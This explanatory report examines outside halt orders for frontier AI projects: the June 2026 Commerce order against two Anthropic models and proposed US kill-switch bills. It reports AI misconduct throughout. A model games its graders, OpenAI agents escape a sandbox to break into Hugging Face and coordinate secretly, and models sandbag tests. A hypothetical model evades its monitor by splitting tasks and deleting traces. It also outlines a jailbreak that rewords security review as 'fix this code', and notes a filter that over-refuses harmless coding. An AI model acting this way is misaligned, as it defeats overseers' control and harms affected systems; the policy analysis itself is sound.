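# Outside intervention in a dangerous AI project: how far the mandate should reach and when it should end

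## What it means to stop an AI project from outside

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence models, called frontier models. Outside intervention means that someone other than the company, usually a government agency or a court, orders part of that work to stop. This binding instruction, called a halt order, may cover training a model, running it or offering it to customers. Whoever issues the order must also decide whether to change anything else about the company and what conditions must be met before the outside body leaves.

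Existing law has few rules on stopping an AI project from outside. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and finds a binding requirement to stop anything in only seven. It finds no rule in any of them on who may authorize a return to service, or on what evidence. No American AI statute lets an official halt a running system; the US government used export controls when it forced two models from the developer Anthropic offline in June 2026. Congress may change that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills or drafts, under consideration in early December, that would give the government power to block dangerous models.

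### How developers make and use a frontier model

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each part of a network of simple computing units influences the next. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable chips. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field for policymakers, divides the work of producing a model into stages. Developers first gather and clean data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips work through that data for weeks or months, adjusting the weights after each mistake. Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good attempts. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

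A training run is any one of these long computations. During a run, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which let them return to an earlier point in training. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, had begun addressing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. This was one of several signs that it was learning to please its graders rather than do its tasks. The company threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

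Once the weights are good enough, the developer attaches tools, filters and an interface, and its own staff are often the first to use the result. This is internal deployment, and it need not lead to a product. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's employees heavily used an unreleased model for coding and data generation while the company had no plans to offer it to anyone else. To release a model publicly, a developer either lets customers send requests to a model that stays on its servers or publishes the weights for anyone to download.

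### What a halt order can act on

An authority can forbid a training run before it begins. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out rules for a hypothetical AI program under direct US government control, with approval points before pre-training, after it, before internal deployment, and before the model gains access to further systems, data or computing power. An outside body could issue orders to a private company at the same points.

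Interrupting a training run is technically easy, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, who expects any delay to come from getting permission. The run can also be resumed later, because its checkpoints survive. For example, in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and held its largest planned run for longer. It did so without any outside order, after some of its AI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28, once new security requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

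Internal use is much messier to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such stop in unusual detail. The company first cut off frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. In mid-August, some training and testing of Astra, the model that worried them most, was running again under tighter controls, while a significant number of other Astra workloads remained on hold. The project as a whole was never simply on or off. An authority that orders a company to "stop the project" therefore leaves dozens of such decisions to be made, and unless it has its own engineers, the developer's employees will make them.

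Stopping an AI project becomes harder after release, particularly with agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can act as well as answer. Perez counts six places where someone can interrupt a running agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different firms may control these, and interrupting the agent at only one of them is not sufficient. If the provider stops the model, instructions already issued may still be carried out. If someone shuts down the program's server, someone else can start the program elsewhere. Interrupting an agent also does not undo messages already sent or payments already made. Models with published weights are even harder to stop, because no order to the developer can retrieve the copies.

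*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training, restricting post-training and restricting inference (the running of a finished model) as separate capacities, and points out that limits on training become less relevant once a dangerous model exists. An order that covers only the training run can therefore come too late, even if the developer obeys it immediately.

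### What remains when the run has stopped

If an order to stop an AI project works, the chips stop running, but the developer still has nearly everything it had the day before: the weights from the last checkpoint, the earlier checkpoints, the code, the data, the chips, and a staff who know what they did and why it worked.

The weights matter most, because they are compact enough to steal and complete enough to use. Even a half-finished model has value. A developer that keeps its base model has already completed the most computationally demanding stage, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. Knowledge is harder to contain. For a worldwide halt, Barnett and colleagues list measures as intrusive as tracking the location and employer of key researchers, to make sure none of them has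 joined a secret project. An authority dealing with one company is unlikely to go that far, so a researcher who leaves during the halt can take the method to a competitor.

The commercial pressure also remains. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" from its new security standards, and estimated that its expanded monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Days earlier, its chief rival, Anthropic, had maintained that it needed no pause as long as it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). Such competition has already influenced safety rules. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's scaling policy in 2025 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing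 it.

People disagree about how far the mandate should reach because they disagree about where the danger lies. Stopping a run is enough if the danger lay only in that run. But if it lay in how the company makes decisions, the same people will eventually start another run with the same weights, under the same pressure and with less cash.

### A ladder of powers

In a hypothetical case, a developer is four weeks into reinforcement learning on a new model. The developer's monitoring software flags large suspicious actions, but an engineer discovers that the model has been breaking forbidden tasks into pieces too small to trigger a flag, then deleting the traces. Meanwhile, three hundred employees are using a checkpoint from the second week to write code. The engineer reports the model's behavior, and an outside body orders the run stopped.

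California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert their monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from January 2027. But as Perez observes, neither statute gives anyone authority to interrupt the model. The table lists the powers a legislature could add, from least to most intrusive.

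| Power | What it would add in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Stop | The run ends. The order must also name the second-week checkpoint, or three hundred people will go on using it. |
| Preserve evidence and secure weights | The developer may not delete logs, code or checkpoints, and must lock down every copy of the weights so that nobody can leak them or quietly restart the run. |
| Investigate | Inspectors read the logs, question staff and test the saved checkpoints to learn when the evasion began and whether older models do it too. |
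| Order repairs | The developer must rebuild the monitor, fix the training tasks that rewarded evasion, and retrain from a checkpoint that predates it. |
| Supervise | Inspectors stay on after the restart, receive the monitor's alerts and can stop the run again. |
| Replace managers or split the firm | If executives ignored earlier warnings, the outside body removes them, or separates model development from the business that profits from it. |
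| Take control | A public authority runs the company and decides whether to train the model at all. |

The ranking is only approximate. Seizing the weights of a company's best model could hurt the company more than ordering it to fix one piece of software. The lower powers are also less routine than they seem. Of the American proposals Perez examined, only the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require a developer to preserve its weights and operating records when it receives a stop order.

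Three kinds of mandate correspond to different parts of the ladder. A minimal mandate only authorizes the outside body to stop the hazardous activity and check that it has stopped. In the invented case, the body could end the run, withdraw the second-week checkpoint, and get enough access to confirm both. A conditional-restart mandate allows work to resume once the developer has made specified repairs, so the outside body also needs the power to investigate, to order those repairs and probably to supervise for a time. A full-remedy mandate extends to the developer's management, structure or ownership. Its extreme form is conservatorship, in which a public authority takes temporary control of a company to restore it and hand it back.

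OpenAI's summer pause and Anthropic's rollback in February both looked like conditional restarts, but each company wrote its own conditions and judged whether it had met them. An outside mandate mainly gives that judgment to someone else.

### When the outside body leaves

An exit condition is the fact, finding or date that ends the outside body's role. A date is the simplest kind. Perez proposes that emergency orders should expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary, which lawyers call a sunset. A date requires no evaluation of the model and arrives whether or not the model has changed.

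The authority can instead wait for a finding that the danger has passed, which requires someone to test the model and others to believe the result. Or it can wait until repairs are complete. Anthropic did something similar internally in April 2026, when it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, flagged more than a tenth of those in use, and put each one back only after fixing it. A list of repairs is easy to check, but it may not contain the right repairs.

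Under a safety case requirement, the developer must do more: it must present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that resuming is acceptably safe. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case before any paused run restarts, but concedes that nobody can yet build a full one for models much more advanced than those of 2025. If applied strictly, this condition could keep a project closed for years. The last way an intervention can end is by court ruling. A judge who finds that the authority exceeded its powers or had too little evidence can end the intervention without deciding whether the model is safe.

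With each of these, the outside body may leave too early or stay too long. If it leaves too early, work resumes while the hazard is still present, and current testing makes this mistake easy to make. After its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. Its April repairs also had gaps, such as human reviewers sometimes dismissing automated flags as false alarms, and the company thinks such gaps may have contributed to the incidents. Perez cites experiments in which models deliberately failed tests meant to measure their abilities, so a clean result from the model in the invented case, which evades monitoring, would be weak grounds for leaving.

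Staying too long does harm that is harder to see, because it consists mostly of things that never happen. Customers lose a tool they rely on, which is why California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Less careful competitors catch up. A halt can also block the research needed to end it. When OpenAI began moving paused work into its new secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment research, since that work produces the evidence needed to proceed. If the outside body in the invented case bans every use of the model, it also bans the experiments that could explain the evasion, and without them no one can produce a finding or a safety case.

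An outside body's mandate also limits the conditions it can set for leaving. A body that may only stop the run and check that it has stopped cannot make its exit conditional on a rebuilt monitor, because it has no power to order one or inspect the result. Its exit has to depend on a date, a judge, or someone else's finding. A body that may replace the managers can set almost any condition for leaving, and has to decide how long the new managers must perform well before it goes.

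## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models released three days earlier. According to Japan Today, no government had done this to a domestic AI developer before. The order lasted 18 days. Commerce used a power Congress created to control exports, and it never announced what Anthropic would have to do to bring the models back online.

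### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look dangerous.

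A source close to Anthropic told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had notified officials of the coming release several times and nobody objected. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* cites people close to the matter who said that agencies inside the Commerce Department itself had tested Fable and approved its launch.

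That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and seems to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's paper, described the method in a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

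Amazon told Anthropic about the problem. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised it on a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). Jassy told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios.

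Officials spent much of Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, which the caller did not describe. No written order existed yet. The deadline passed with the models still running, while Anthropic's executives argued that the jailbreak was simple and worked on rival models too. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off.

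Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not order the company to switch the models off. But the restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so blocking traffic from abroad would not have satisfied it. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the company cut off access for everyone.

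Lutnick appears to have wanted that result. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that evening that the license rule meant the model could not remain available. Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

### The two steps back

Anthropic flew technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan. The two sides stayed in daily contact, and on June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "trusted partners", more than 100 American companies and agencies according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered the foreign employees of Anthropic and those partners.

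Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because Commerce could name everyone who would get access to it. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

### What export law lets Commerce do

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce normally sets controls by publishing a rule. It can also impose a license requirement on one company immediately by sending it a private notice, known as an "is informed" letter. It has used these letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*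 (2026).

Commerce did not publish its letter to Anthropic, so lawyers had to guess at its legal basis for four days, until Bloomberg obtained and printed the text. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick cited. One, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, allows a license requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

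Neither provision fits easily. The second concerns particular countries, yet Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, and Mayer Brown finds no precedent for that. It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A Fable user sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay where they are. Commerce said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under export law, which suggests lawmakers did not think the law already covered it.

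Commerce could answer that access to a model is equivalent to possession because a foreign rival might copy the model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the regulations don't treat a similar case that way. Engineers can reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version that a computer runs, but showing the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

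*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers a better argument for the government. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify, such as instructions for a cyberattack tool. That would support a control on those answers. To justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them, which was the point in dispute.

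The process behind the order is also a problem. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), from four House members of both parties, asks Lutnick whether he followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

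No court has settled any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic never sued. A future Commerce secretary can therefore send the same letter to another company and face the same unresolved objections.

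### Why Commerce acted

The motive is less certain than the legal basis. The only danger Lutnick named in the letter was diversion to foreign military intelligence, as reported in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, and he gave no facts to support it. Anthropic had to infer that the jailbreak was the trigger, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, supported that conclusion the next day. In his account, reported in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and they reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused.

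Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives a rival explanation, tying the order to a suspicion that someone connected with China had already used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, describe a related dispute in which Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

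Kessler told the committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", but he did not describe the evaluation or make clear whether the problem was a jailbreak or a leak through a partner. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether Commerce got what it needed before it lifted the order, because a jailbreak calls for better filters and a leak calls for better vetting of partners.

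### How far the order reached

As written, the order was narrower than even a minimal mandate. It restricted who could receive two named models, and customers kept access to every other Anthropic product. It did not restrict what the company did with the two models, so staff who were American citizens or permanent residents could continue to train, test and run them. The order imposed a license requirement, which does not stop a training run, secure the weights or remove an executive, and Lutnick did not ask Anthropic to change how it was organized.

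Internal deployment is a partial exception, because the company's many foreign employees lost lawful access to the models for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned at the time that this kind of control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A halt that blocks safety research has the same drawback.

Restricting access was roughly the right response to the danger of outsiders misusing a released model, but it would be the wrong one to loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's intentions. In the invented case of the model that evaded its monitor, an export order would have locked out only the foreign engineers and let the training run continue. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a security research center at Georgetown University, argued in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that public release is a poor main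 checkpoint, since staff can misuse an unreleased model and adversaries can steal it. She would have someone assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter.

### What ended the order

Commerce set no test in advance for lifting the license requirement. Lutnick imposed it "until further notice" and explained how to apply for a license. Officials described their demands inconsistently. One told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could resolve the standoff. Other press accounts, according to Herrera and Nolan, reported that officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build. On June 18 the four House members asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to rescind the order and who would decide. When he did rescind it, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export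 restrictions* (2026) did not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded him.

Anthropic has described one technical change in detail. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and hands the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 now turns away more harmless coding and debugging work. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported their view accurately, it does little to explain why the models were considered too dangerous on June 12 but safe enough on June 30.

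Anthropic also reran Amazon's demonstration on other models, and every one it tried could produce the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Moussouris, who had read the paper, also thought the finding should never have triggered an export control.

Defenders of the order reply that what matters is that the model got past its safeguards at all, even if it did nothing serious this time. thezvi reports this argument, rejects it, and proposes an experiment that would settle the matter. Testers would choose real, unpatched code that Mythos had found a way to attack and weaker models had not. They would have someone attack it through Fable using Amazon's technique, then compare the results with the same attempt on weaker models. Commerce could have announced such an experiment on June 12 as its condition for lifting the order.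 It would have taken days, and both sides would have known what counted as passing.

Lutnick made the decision both times. On June 26 he cited "significant progress" in the talks, and on June 30 he cited his bureau's new evaluation of the diversion risk. He also relied on commitments from Anthropic. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) lists them from his letter: to look for and address security risks in the two models, to work with the government on protocols for them and for future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed, and he gave no date when that right would lapse.

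The company's own list of commitments is longer. It will give government testers early access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also report significant jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for government research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. According to HSF Kramer (2026), it also changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' nationality. That may let Anthropic obey any similar order from Commerce without shutting out Americans.

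The order only restricted access, but it ended with a repair and lasting supervision that extends to models Anthropic has not built yet. The Commerce Department got both by bargaining. Anthropic, last valued at more than $900 billion, had a share sale ahead, and each day offline hurt the company. An outside body that can only halt a project can therefore obtain much more than a halt, if the halt does enough damage. Such concessions are also hard for anyone else to check, because no statute defines them and no court reviews them.

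Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. In Anthropic's proposal, a jailbreak scores higher if it takes users further beyond what existing tools can do, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to turn into an attack, and is easy to find. Judging by Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would have scored low on the first criterion. The scale is meant partly for governments, which have no agreed standard for when to act.

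### Criticism and defense

Most critics objected more to how the government acted than to its power to act. Adam Gleave, who runs the research firm FAR.AI, called the process "very ad hoc". Rasser argued in July, in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), that the United States has no trusted way to evaluate such risks and no proportionate remedies for them, which leaves only blunt tools. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that policy was being made through private letters to individual companies. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent statutory process.

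The second complaint was unequal treatment. Commerce sent no such letter to OpenAI, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set. That is a fair reason to watch Mythos more closely, but it does not answer the point about the jailbreak, which had produced nothing that weaker models could not produce.

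Some suspected that the order was revenge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then weakened the denial by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right about Anthropic. If Commerce had published its reasons for the order, it could have cited them in response.

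The shutdown also hurt people who were using the models for defense. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift it, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one. Toner thought export control was a poor tool because it cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the model to protect themselves.

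The order's supporters mostly blamed Anthropic's conduct on June 12. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." Another source familiar with the government's thinking said none of it would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Even thezvi, who considers the jailbreak harmless, thinks that the company should have taken Fable 5 down first and argued afterwards, and that the White House needs the power to demand this in an emergency.

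That last argument is good. Officials cannot spend months writing a rule when a possibly dangerous model is already in public use, and 18 days is short by the standards of regulation. But urgency excuses silence only at the start, and by June 30 Commerce had more than two weeks to write down what it had found and what had changed.

### De facto licensing

"This is a de-facto licensing regime," a person familiar with the order told Axios the day after the shutdown. Two months later, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued the same point at length. On June 2, Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The letter to Anthropic followed ten days later. On June 26, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6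 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then waited until July for approval of a broad launch. In August the administration reportedly finished the framework for these "voluntary" reviews and declined to publish it.

Officials' statements support this reading. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

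The executive order did not require OpenAI to agree to its delay, but OpenAI was not choosing freely, because it had watched Commerce take a rival's best product off the market. In the summer of 2026, the strongest American models were in effect subject to licensing, without the protections that normally come with it, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to grant that power openly, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

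## Federal bills in the United States: who may order a halt, and who may end it

Members of Congress have begun drafting the open grant of power that critics of the June order wanted. On July 23, 2026, House members introduced two bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, that would let a federal official halt a dangerous model. Anthropic has been showing lawmakers its own draft bill, and in November another group of House members published an outline for a SAFE AI Act. None had become law by early December. The proposals differ on who can order a halt, how much danger justifies it and, most of all, what ends it.

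### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House as H.R. 9917. The text Lieu's office posted, dated July 13, would give emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent.

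Only large systems and large companies fall under the bill. A system qualifies if the computing power that went into it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company qualifies if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These definitions exclude a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing yet, and probably a developer that only publishes weights for download. The Secretary would have to revise both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, so these limits might soon change.

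Each covered company would need the technical means to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving systems that depend on it, such as a hospital's, to a backup or an earlier version.

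The Secretary may issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- A model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- A model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
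- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

The Secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, so a laboratory result showing that a model could help someone build a biological weapon would not be enough. But three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* mentions coding agents that have run destructive commands on companies' live data without permission. Such an incident might qualify, and a zealous Secretary could find a reason to intervene almost every month. The main restraint is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

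After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance, inspecting the site if necessary, and may also issue subpoenas and investigate. This is close to a pure minimal mandate, since the text doesn't mention repairs or the company's management or ownership. However, the list of actions the Secretary may order is open-ended, so a bold Secretary might try to order a repair.

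### How a Kill Switch order would end

A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't respond within five days, the petition counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that only just met the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the model in 25 days.

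The posted text sets no expiry date for an order, no test for lifting it, and no duty to review the facts again. A developer that needed three months to find and fix the fault would by then have missed both deadlines for objecting. It could only ask the Secretary to lift the order, which is roughly the position Anthropic was in with Lutnick in June. A court might read "proportionate" as a limit on how long an order may last, but only if the company had sued in time.

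A renewable sunset of the kind Perez proposes would force the Secretary to reconsider the halt before it could be extended. Nobody can know in advance how long it will take to understand why a model sabotaged its own shutdown, which is an argument for setting no end date, but under a renewable sunset the halt could be renewed if more time were needed.

### Does the bill reach training?

The actions in the bill concern running a model and giving people access to it, and none mentions training. An order to stop running a model would probably still interrupt reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce attempts before software can score them, but pre-training would probably continue.

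It is less clear whether the bill covers unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) interprets it as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. The wording allows a broader reading, because that condition appears in the definition of the company, not the definition of the technology. Once a company qualifies by offering one commercial model, its unreleased models would seem to be covered too, if they cost enough to build.

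In the hypothetical case of the model that evaded its monitor, the broad reading would let the Secretary act that same day to stop both the reinforcement learning and the employees' use of the earlier checkpoint. Under the narrow reading, the department would have no power until the company put the model on sale. Adding one sentence to the bill would resolve the ambiguity.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

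The sponsors presented the bill as a response to an incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, two days before they introduced it. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, during an internal test that instructs models to attempt advanced hacking. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it involved two of its most advanced models. Lieu's office identified GPT-5.6 Sol as the model that escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Broadband Breakfast, citing Roll Call, adds that the test used a model OpenAI had not released. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* summarizes later reports that agents got around safeguards and coordinated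 through an unauthorized message board.

The bill probably would not have applied. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), and this one began during such a test. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

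The department could reply that the agents left the test when they left the sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as something that takes place in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could rely on that phrase. It could also argue that the models were pursuing the goal it had given them, which was to hack, and had only chosen a forbidden target. The department might do better to argue that the agents had concealed what they were doing from OpenAI's monitoring. A court could accept any of these arguments, but an official should not have to guess how it would rule while a rogue agent is loose on another company's network.

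*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) also presents the bill as a response to the June order against Anthropic. That case fits even less well, because Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing the model, and the fear was that people would misuse the model, not that it would pursue goals of its own. So the bill may not cover either event its sponsors cite, although it would at least ensure that the companies had a working off switch.

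The exclusion has a sensible purpose. If every alarming test result exposed developers to a shutdown order, they would have good reason to run fewer tests. Congress could protect testing and still cover Hugging Face by excluding only behavior that stays inside the test environment.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House as H.R. 9925. Most of it concerns safety plans, audits and incident reports, but section 8 contains the most detailed halt power of the four proposals. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, including training, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The power applies to any company that has trained such a model, whatever its revenue.

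Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable danger that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The danger must come from the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

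The Secretary can begin with a provisional order on weaker evidence. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent to allow it. The table compares this procedure with the one in the AI Kill Switch Act.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
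| First challenge | Petition within 48 hours; answer due in five days | Request for a hearing within 10 days; ruling due in 30, and Commerce must justify the order |
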